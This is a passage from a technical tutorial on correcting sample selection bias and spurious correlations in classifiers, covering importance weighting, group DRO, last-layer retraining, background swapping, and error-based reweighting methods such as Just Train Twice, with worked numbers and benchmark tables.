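Let z be the combination of animal and setting, and suppose that selection depends on nothing else about the picture. The selected cases then have the distribution

P(x, y, z | s=1) = P(x, y, z) × P(s=1 | z) / P(s=1).

Give each selected case the weight

w(z) = P(s=1) / P(s=1 | z).

This is the inverse of the last factor in the distribution, so the two cancel in the weighted average:

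E[w(z) ℓ(f(x), y) | s=1] = E[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The left side is an average over selected cases, which the developer can estimate, and the right side is the expected loss in the whole population. The derivation works only if every combination has some chance of selection. If owners never photograph cats outdoors, the sample has no outdoor cats to weight.

In the walks-and-sofas example, the inclusion rate is 0.9 for dogs outdoors and cats indoors, and 0.1 for dogs indoors and cats outdoors. The four combinations are equally common, so the overall chance of selection is 0.5. The first group therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the second gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With these weights, the sample's 900 outdoor dogs count as 500 pictures, and so do its 100 outdoor cats. The developer can also find the weights without the inclusion rates, by dividing each combination's share of the population by its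 share of the sample (25%/45% and 25%/5%).

The same weights can correct a test score, which Zadrozny considered the more important use. A classifier that uses only the setting correctly labels 1,800 of the 2,000 sampled pictures. After weighting, its 1,800 correct answers count as 1,000 and the 200 errors also count as 1,000, so its estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as in deployment.

### Effective sample size

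Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few pictures account for much of the total weight. Statisticians measure this drop in precision by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pictures that would give an equally precise average. If the loss has the same variance within every combination, this number is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each picture's weight.

Suppose that the population is balanced and the bias ratio is q. Pictures that fit the correlation have a weight of 1/(2q), and counterexamples have a weight of 1/(2(1−q)). For n pictures, the weights add up to n and their squares add up to

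n × [q/(4q²) + (1−q)/(4(1−q)²)] = n / [4q(1−q)].

The effective sample size is 4q(1−q) × n. The alternative is to discard typical pictures at random until all four combinations are equally common. This keeps a fraction 2(1−q) of the pictures if the counterexamples are evenly divided between the two animals.

| Bias ratio | Weight of a typical picture | Weight of a counterexample | Effective sample size with weighting | Share left after discarding |
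|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 10 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 50 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | none to weight | 0% | 0% |

A million pictures with a bias ratio of 0.99 are about as useful as 40,000 balanced ones. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) warn that reweighting has large estimation errors when selection is strong and data are limited. They instead propose a classifier optimized for the worst case.

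*Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* (Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues, 2024) shows both the benefit and the drawback of correction in a study of COVID-19 patients in a London hospital. The study compared death rates between ethnic groups. During the first wave, Black patients appeared to have a lower risk of death than white patients, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' death rates over time) of 0.63 after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. But the data included only people in hospital, and both ethnicity and disease severity affected who was admitted.

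The researchers used national figures to estimate that, among adults who survived the period, the chance of admission was 0.126% for white people and 0.238% for Black people. They assumed it was 90% for people of any ethnicity who died of COVID-19. By the odds-ratio rule, these rates multiply the odds ratio between being Black and dying by (0.9 × 0.00126) / (0.00238 × 0.9) = 0.53, so selection alone could make Black patients seem much less likely to die than white patients.

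Weighting each patient by the inverse of these chances changed the hazard ratio to 1.06. The 95% confidence interval widened from 0.39 to 1.00 to 0.56 to 2.00, partly because a white survivor now counted about 700 times as much as a patient who had died. Changing most of the assumed rates made little difference, but the estimates rose substantially under the assumption that people from ethnic minorities who died were less likely than others to have reached hospital. Learoyd and colleagues judged the correction a success because it brought the result closer to those of other studies, but one of those studies had supplied the admission figures, so the agreement is not entirely independent.

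### From wages to classifiers

Correcting a sample by modelling selection became prominent in economics. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that preceded his 1979 article, Heckman (1977) considered wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. If women with children are less likely to take a job, a regression on working women can suggest that children affect wages even if they affect only the decision to work.

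Heckman showed that selection acts like a variable missing from the regression. His method estimates each person's chance of being in the sample, then converts it into a number that falls towards zero as the chance approaches one. Adding that number to the regression removes the bias if the unobserved influences on work and wages follow a joint normal distribution. When he applied the method to American women aged 30 to 44, he found evidence of selection bias in estimates of how much they worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages.

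This method counts every observed worker once, unlike importance weighting. It can handle selection on unrecorded traits, which weights based on recorded variables cannot, but it requires a strong assumption about how those traits are distributed.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) studied weighting each training example by the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability in training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) cites his result that weighting may be unnecessary when the model can represent the true relationship, since ordinary fitting is then the best method for large samples. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will follow the part of the curve with the most weight.

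In 2004, Zadrozny proved the weighting identity for any classifier and any loss, provided that selection depends only on the input. If selection also depends on the label, the correction needs a record of whatever controlled selection, as in the dog-and-cat derivation. She also tested which classifiers need correcting, using census-type records in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to be selected. With more data, logistic regression approached the accuracy it would have had on a random sample, while naive Bayes, a simpler method, got worse.

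### Why the weights can stop working

A large neural network can fit every training example, so it does not have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of test pictures classified as dogs.

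The logistic loss explains why. For a large margin m, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w).

In the walks-and-sofas sample, a counterexample has nine times the weight of a typical picture, which has the same effect as requiring its margin to be larger by ln 9, or about 2.2. That is a big difference when margins are around 3. But once a network has classified every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its margins larger. When they reach 100, a difference of 2.2 hardly matters. The position of the class boundary depends on the relative sizes of the margins, so the weights affect it less as the margins grow.

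In the limit, a linear classifier reaches the max-margin boundary, which depends on where the training examples are, not on how often each is counted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyzed this effect, including for neural networks, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zadrozny had already noticed that selection does not systematically affect a classifier designed to find this boundary if the classes are separable and every kind of input can be selected.

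Many developers stop training long before this limit. Byrd and Lipton also weighted the classes when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four. Stopping early may therefore give a useful correction, although its size depends on when training stops.

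Regularisation, which discourages large parameters, can preserve some of the effect of importance weighting by keeping the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, did this, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the selection rates. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication, found that the L2 penalty restored some of the effect only when the training data were balanced, which is when weighting is less necessary.

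Wang and colleagues instead blame the shape of the loss, and replace its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. Multiplying this loss by nine is the same as dividing the margin by nine, however large the margin becomes, so the weight keeps its influence. For a linear problem with unequal classes, they prove that the max-margin classifier's error stays above one in eight when the imbalance is severe. Their weighted loss can bring the error close to zero, but the theorem uses the cube of the usual weight, so a class that is ten times rarer gets a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

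In experiments with networks that fit all the training data, weighting the examples had little effect with the usual loss. Weighting with the new loss improved accuracy on both pictures of cats and dogs and portraits, by as much as 9% over the weighted version of the usual loss. Discarding examples to balance the data was also competitive, because removing pictures, unlike reweighting them, can move the max-margin boundary.

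### Training for the worst group

Weighting also requires a guess about how common each combination will be in deployment. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids this by minimising the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over f: max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g].

A group is a combination of label and confounding signal, such as cats outdoors. The average loss on any mixture of groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, so if the worst group's loss is low, the average loss is low on every mixture. Training works like importance weighting with weights that shift towards the groups with the highest loss. The developer has to know each training picture's group, but the finished classifier needs only the picture.

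Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to test this method. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The 4,795 training pictures include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Giving every group equal weight would reduce the effective sample size to about 650, and the network would still have only 56 pictures from which to learn about waterbirds on land.

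The table shows worst-group accuracy on test examples. CelebA is the hair-colour task, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
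| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks fitted nearly all the examples in every group, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to improve. A strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevented such a close fit, so the networks made some errors. These errors fell on the rare groups under the ordinary loss, but group DRO spread them more evenly and lowered average accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, however, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the task.

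Models also generalise less well on small groups. In the regularised Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

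### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. Most image classifiers convert a picture into a list of features, and a final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features describe both the animal and the background, the problem may be that the final layer gives the background too much weight.

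Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on Waterbirds pictures with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. When the background had matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. When it had matched in all of them, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. The networks could therefore recognise the birds well, but misclassified many of them when the background didn't match.

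Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the network's learned features and fits a new final layer by logistic regression on a small set of images, with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes on a single GPU. It worked better when the small set contained new images rather than images from the original training set, probably because the network had already fitted the training images closely.

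These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which might explain why they recognised the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a digit in the top half and something harder to recognise below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new final layer could recover the harder signal almost perfectly. It often could even when the digit always matched, but it did much worse when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck. These results add to the earlier experiments on simplicity bias, which showed which signal the networks used, by showing that an unused signal can still be present in the features.

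### Swapping the background

Weighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining all require some counterexamples. A developer who knows the confounding signal can sometimes make them. Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 method cuts each animal out of its picture, fills the hole in the background, and pastes the animal onto a background from another picture. It chooses the backgrounds at random, so they no longer depend on the animal.

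The method needs a program that can separate the animal from its background. For Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer trained one on 287 pictures, each divided into a grid of patches that they labelled as bird or background. The labels can be crude, but they must cover the whole bird. When patches that contained only part of a bird counted as background, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because pieces of birds remained in the new backgrounds. How the gap left by the bird is filled matters much less, since a single average colour did only slightly worse than a neural network designed for the task.

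The table gives worst-group accuracy from their 2026 tests on Waterbirds, with and without the two small groups in the training data. The "exact outlines" method, developed earlier by Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues, also changes foregrounds and backgrounds but needs a precise outline of every bird.

| Method | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
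| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Without counterexamples, group DRO could not measure loss on the missing groups and DFR had no balanced set of pictures for retraining its final layer, so both did worse than ordinary training. General-purpose augmentation, which mixed pictures together and varied their colours, also reduced worst-group accuracy, from 33.4% to 15.9%.

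Waterbirds is a favourable test for background swapping, because its creators also made the test pictures by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The advantage was smaller on computer-generated pictures of dogs. In the hardest of six versions of that task, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, while the method that used exact outlines reached 66.7%. CLIP, which was not trained on the task, reached 79.9%, perhaps because its training data included so many dogs. On a new set of computer-generated vehicles, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, and the exact-outlines method did about as well.

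Background swapping corrects only for backgrounds. An animal cut from a phone photograph keeps the phone's sharpening and the original lighting. If either correlates with the label, the correlation will remain after the swap, and the developer would need a different augmentation to remove it.

### Predicting only for patients like those in the study

Medical researchers may have no outcomes at all for some kinds of patient. *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a program should not make predictions for such patients. One of the paper's designs, T-Net, uses two networks. The first learns to distinguish patients who stayed in the study from those who dropped out, whose characteristics are on record but whose outcomes are not. The second learns to predict outcomes from the patients who stayed. T-Net makes a prediction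 only if a new patient resembles those who stayed, and refers everyone else to a clinician. A second design, MT-Net, combines the two tasks in one network, which helps when data are scarce.

The researchers tested these designs on simulated patients and on real diabetes and COVID-19 records from which they had removed some outcomes. On the real records, T-Net's average AUROC was always within 0.005 of that of an ideal system given exact information about which patients the study represented. Three methods designed to correct for selection did worse on the excluded patients than on the included ones, with average gaps of 5% to 8% for COVID-19 and 15% to 33% for diabetes.

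This comparison favours T-Net because Chauhan and colleagues scored it only on the patients it accepted, but scored the correction methods on everyone. The ideal system used the same prediction network as an uncorrected one and differed only in which patients counted towards its score. The results therefore show that T-Net could identify patients who resembled those in the study, but not that it made better predictions for them.

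The simulated data were also an extreme case, because selection followed a formula that made a single rule right for essentially every included patient and wrong for every excluded one. Inclusion depended almost entirely on patients' characteristics, so some kinds of patient had practically no chance of selection and no weights could have represented them. Declining to predict is sensible in that situation, but if such patients are only rare in the data, weighting would at least produce a prediction for them.

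Declining to predict can also harm patients. The people missing from studies may belong to groups that already get worse care, and a referral helps them only if a clinician is available. Chauhan and colleagues recommend always training an uncorrected model as well. If that model does no worse on the target population than on the study population, the selection is probably harmless, and a correction could make predictions less accurate.

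### Collecting every combination

The most direct remedy is to decide in advance how many pictures of each combination to collect. A photographer who needs 2,000 pictures would take 500 of each animal in each setting. Every weight is then 1, and the effective sample size is the full 2,000. Kirichenko and colleagues used no special training method when they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird only half the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 73.8% when the background matched 95% of the time.

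Counterexamples can be expensive, and the formula for effective sample size helps decide how many to buy. Suppose a typical picture costs £1, a counterexample costs £9, and the budget is £1,800.

| Typical pictures | Counterexamples | Bias ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.9 | 360 |
| 450 | 150 | 0.75 | 450 |
| 180 | 180 | 0.5 | 360 |

The best ratio of typical pictures to counterexamples is the square root of the ratio of their costs, here three to one. This assumes the weights work as intended. A more even split may be safer for a large network that will fit every picture, even though it yields fewer pictures.

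Balancing an existing dataset is less reliable because it discards data, and it did not help on the two text tasks that Dharmasiri and colleagues tested. Collecting new pictures avoids this loss, but the collector still has to know which signals to balance. In a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs outdoors, all the outdoor cats could have been photographed at dusk. Randomising the order in which the pictures are taken, as Dietterich advised for the insects, and using the same cameras for both animals would reduce such risks.

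## Correction from a few counterexamples

Importance weighting requires knowing the setting of each picture, which most datasets do not record. Several methods use a network's mistakes instead. Networks tend to learn the easier signal first. If that signal is the background, a network that has learned only the background will misclassify a cat on grass, so its errors can be used to find pictures that should get more weight. These methods can work only if the sample contains some counterexamples.

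### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first tested when a correlation in the training data does harm. They coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST so that 99% of the training pictures of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test pictures in which digit and colour were unrelated, against 96.4% when trained on unbiased pictures. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the same correlation did it almost no harm.

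When the correlation was harmful, the loss on typical pictures soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose at first and fell only later. Nam and colleagues use this difference to train two networks side by side, one to be as biased as possible and the other to learn from the examples the first gets wrong.

Let p be the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p. The first network minimises a generalised version,

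GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

with q set to 0.7. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss. Its gradient is p^q times the usual gradient, so an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence on training and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which reinforces whatever it learned first.

The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss on each example by

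W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B is the biased network's cross-entropy on that example and CE_D is the second network's. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a typical picture a probability of 0.99 and the second network gives it 0.8. W is then 0.04. For a counterexample, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.5, which makes W 0.85. If 1% of the pictures were counterexamples, these weights would give them about 17% of the total.

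At each step, the program draws a batch of pictures, updates the first network with GCE, and updates the second with the weighted loss. It calculates the weights from a moving average of each example's losses, which makes training more stable.

The method depends on the generalised loss. When the first network used ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network scored 49.9% on the coloured digits, no better than ordinary training. The full method scored 74.0%. An ordinary network partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its losses do not separate the counterexamples clearly enough from the other examples.

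### Accuracy as the counterexamples run out

The table shows 2020 results on test pictures in which the two signals were unrelated. In corrupted CIFAR-10, most pictures in each class share one kind of distortion, such as snow, fog or JPEG compression. Of the three methods, only Group DRO used labels for the colour or distortion.

| Dataset | Bias ratio | Counterexamples in training | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
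|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground-coloured MNIST | 95% | 3,000 | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| | 98% | 1,200 | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| | 99% | 600 | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| | 99.5% | 300 | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 2,500 | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| | 98% | 1,000 | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| | 99% | 500 | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| | 99.5% | 250 | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

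Darlow and colleagues cite the decline as evidence that Learning from Failure depends on bias-free examples. The method does depend on them, but the paper does not show how ordinary training performed at the same bias ratios. On the digits, ordinary training declined faster, so the advantage of Learning from Failure grew from 8 percentage points to 28. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage peaked at about 19 points and then fell to 14.

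One of the paper's experiments is harder to explain by counterexamples. Its training set has 1,941 photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall and diving under water. The test photographs show the same actions elsewhere. Learning from Failure scored 63.0%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training, though the ordinary score varied by about 6 points between runs. If the workers sorted the photographs correctly, the training set contained no counterexamples, so some of the gain probably came from giving more weight to photographs that were hard for other reasons.

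### ReBias

Sometimes a developer knows what kind of signal is misleading but cannot label it. Texture is an example, since nobody can list every texture of fur or grass. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) build the bias into a network's design. A network that sees only small patches of a picture can recognise texture but not the overall shape of an animal. Their method, ReBias, trains a normal network so that its outputs depend as little as possible on those of the small-patch network.

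ReBias measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. A simple version for a batch of m pictures is

HSIC = Σ f̃ᵢⱼ g̃ᵢⱼ / (m − 1)²,

where f̃ᵢⱼ is the similarity between f's outputs for pictures i and j, minus an average similarity, and g̃ᵢⱼ is the same for g. The sum is large if both networks give similar outputs for the same pairs of pictures. Reducing it pushes f to separate pictures that g treats as alike, such as a dog and a cat on the same grass. The full objective is

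minimise over f: L(f) + λ × max over g of [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)],

where L is the ordinary loss and the two constants λ and λ_g, both 1 in the experiments, set the balance. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction study, describes the training as two alternating updates. The first changes f to reduce its own loss plus the penalty. The second changes g to reduce its own loss minus the penalty, so g keeps classifying from texture while exposing any dependence that remains.

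The ReBias penalty, like the first of the two that Veitch and colleagues studied, would penalise a perfect classifier on a biased sample, because an f that is always right cannot be independent of a g that is often right. It can therefore reduce the dependence but should not remove it completely.

Bahng and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. These results come from the version of the paper published in 2020.

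| Bias ratio | Counterexamples in training (approximate) | Ordinary training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.4% | 22.7% |

ReBias improved most on ordinary training when there were about 180 counterexamples. With 600, ordinary training did well and ReBias did not improve on it, and with 60 both methods did badly. The scores are not a fair basis for ranking ReBias against Learning from Failure, because the network and the colouring were both different. At a bias ratio of 99%, ordinary training scored 89.1% here and 50.3% on the coloured digits.

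### What the misclassified examples contain

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the error set E. They then train a second network with the loss

λ_up × Σ ℓ (examples in E) + Σ ℓ (all other examples),

where λ_up is the extra weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on the CelebA hair-colour task. Group DRO, which had group labels for the training data, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

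More than half of the pictures in the Waterbirds error set fitted the correlation. The proportions in the paper imply that the set held about 257 pictures: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 4 landbirds on land and 136 waterbirds on water. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set reduced worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so giving them extra weight had helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. Part of the method's success on this dataset may therefore come from correcting the imbalance between classes.

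The mix of groups in the error set mattered more than the specific pictures. Replacing each picture with a random one from the same group gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, almost the same as before. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% of the error set belonged to the worst group, and the method raised worst-group accuracy by less than 5 points.

### Hard examples that are not counterexamples

A network can also misclassify a picture because the animal is blurred, the breed is rare or the label is wrong. Nam and colleagues note that networks learn randomly labelled examples late in training. They see this as support for their account of easy and hard signals, but it also means mislabelled pictures will resemble counterexamples. A dataset with a bias ratio of 99.5% and 2% of its labels wrong would contain about four mislabelled pictures for every counterexample.

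Just Train Twice gives extra weight to everything in the error set, including examples with wrong labels. The weight W in Learning from Failure offers some protection against wrong labels. If both networks assign a wrong label a probability of 0.02, W is 0.5 instead of the 0.85 in the earlier example. But if the second network memorises the wrong label, CE_D falls and W rises towards 1, so the protection disappears.

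Fazla and Hashemi show that choosing training data by a single measure of difficulty can work much worse than choosing it at random. They trained networks on a tenth of MetaShift's cat and dog images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.2% when they chose the hardest tenth by EL2N and 66.0% when they chose a tenth at random.

Their own method, from June 2026, scores the two signals separately. It first trains a network on the easy examples, resetting each example's weight after every pass to exp(−loss / median loss). It then freezes that network and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. The first network already supplies most of the answer on a typical picture, but it is confidently wrong on a counterexample, so the second network has to learn to recognize the animal to correct it.

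The average loss of each network over its training gives every picture one score for the background and another for the animal. The method takes pictures whose background was hard to learn from, up to a tenth of the dataset. If these do not fill the quota, it adds typical pictures according to the animal score. An ordinary network trained on this tenth had these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training on all data, balanced by class | Ordinary training on the selected tenth |
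|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured MNIST, bias ratio 99.5% | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars (cars with misleading surroundings) | 66.0% | 84.3% |

The scores for coloured MNIST are not comparable with those from 2020, which were averages over all groups.

### Finding counterexamples by distance

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for counterexamples in the features of an ordinary trained network. Their December 2025 paper uses a simple model in which each picture has the features (Ba, y), plus noise. The label y is +1 or −1, the background a equals y with probability ρ, and B is the strength of the background relative to the animal. The centre of class y is then ((2ρ − 1)By, y). Ignoring the noise, the squared distance from a picture to its own class's centre, minus the squared distance to the other centre, is

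d = −4[(2ρ − 1)B²ay + 1].

For a typical picture, ay is 1, so d is negative. For a counterexample, ay is −1, and d is positive whenever (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1. If ρ is 0.95, this happens when B is above about 1.05. So when the background is strong enough, the counterexamples are closer to the wrong class.

In this model, a mislabelled typical picture has an even larger d than a counterexample, because neither of its features matches its label. To help remove such pictures, the method averages the two parts of each class with equal weight, which cancels the background, and learns to rescale the features so that each picture moves towards its class's new average. It keeps an outlier only if its rescaled features are closer to its labelled class. A picture of a cat on a sofa labelled "dog" would still be closer to the cats, so the method would drop it. Finally, it retrains the classifier's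 last layer on equal numbers of the remaining outliers and typical pictures.

Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 79.5% on CivilComments. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%. However, the researchers fitted the rescaling on validation data, which may contain a larger share of counterexamples than the training data. They acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker correlations, where counterexamples do not lie closer to the wrong class.

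A follow-up, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), proposes candidates from several pretrained networks as well as the one under correction, because a signal mixed up with ordinary variation in one network's features may stand out in another's. The method then tests every candidate in the original network's features, again keeping only pictures that return to their labelled class. Among the compared methods that used no labels for the misleading signal, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks.

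### Modelling the whole input

Generative classifiers learn P(x | y), the probability of each picture given a label, and then use Bayes' rule to get P(y | x). They do not search for counterexamples. To learn P(x | y) well, they have to model the animal as well as the background.

For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to a new picture, tries to remove it under each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, a language model takes the label as its first input and then predicts each word. The program chooses the label that makes the text most probable.

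The table compares worst-group accuracy for networks trained from scratch. The researchers chose all settings by accuracy on validation data from the same source as the training data, without using group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% | 49.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% |
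| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's gradients stayed about as large for typical comments as for counterexamples, and did not shrink during training. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well did not help. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it. The benefit seems to come from modelling the text given the label.

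With this approach, accuracy on ordinary CivilComments test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, and the researchers describe classifying new cases as requiring an impractical amount of computation. In a simulation, a linear generative classifier made almost no use of the misleading feature when the causal one varied little within each class. When the causal feature varied more, the classifier did worse than logistic regression on both typical cases and counterexamples.

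The approach also doesn't undo selection. With unlimited data and perfect learning, both kinds of classifier would give the same probabilities for the walks-and-sofas sample, including the 69% chance that the half-hidden animal outdoors is a dog. The generative classifier's advantage comes from what an imperfect network learns from clear pictures.

### Choosing settings without unbiased data

All these methods have settings, such as the length of training or the extra weight on misclassified examples. Developers normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on validation data, which usually have the same bias as the training data. Liu and colleagues measured how much this affects worst-group accuracy on test data, and the table shows their results.

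| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average accuracy | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, both methods did worse than an ordinary network tuned for accuracy on the worst group. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the networks fit nearly all the training data.

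Many published comparisons avoid the problem by using group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports choosing the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as needing no group labels for validation, but the 86.7% it gives for Waterbirds comes from tuning for worst-group accuracy.

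The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with 119 validation pictures, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. Someone still has to know which signal to label. A developer with such a set could also use it to retrain the last layer instead. In *Let Samples Speak*, last-layer retraining has higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four benchmarks, including 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

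Another option is to fix the settings in advance. Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from earlier work, and Li, Kumar and Pathak trained their diffusion models with standard settings. This avoids tuning that favors a biased network, but the developer has no evidence that the settings suit a new dataset.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods when data were scarce and the validation set had the same strong bias as the training set. Even with group labels, they had too few counterexamples to choose the methods' settings reliably. They argue that earlier evaluations overestimated how well such methods work in practice, because their validation sets often had plenty of counterexamples.

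At a bias ratio of 99%, a validation set of 1,000 pictures has about ten counterexamples, five of dogs indoors and five of cats outdoors. If a classifier's true accuracy on one of these groups is 80%, an estimate from five pictures has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 64 pictures per group, which would require 12,800 validation pictures from the same source. It would usually be easier to photograph 64 dogs indoors and 64 cats outdoors.

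## Correction when every training example is biased

If every dog in a dataset is outdoors and every cat is indoors, the bias ratio is 100%, and a classifier can label every training picture correctly by identifying either the animal or the setting. Importance weighting can't correct the bias because there are no outdoor cats or indoor dogs to weight more heavily. A network that relies on the setting also makes no training errors that could be used to correct it. The developer must decide which signal matters, either by assumption or with information from outside the sample.

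Filtering can easily produce a dataset in which every example is biased. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one made from restaurant reviews. The filter kept reviews that mentioned the ambience only if they were positive, and the others only if they were negative. The training set had 4,038 of these reviews and the test set had 4,279 that broke the pattern, so exceptions were common before the filtering. A model trained on the filtered reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever the text mentioned ambience.

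### Two rules that fit the same sample

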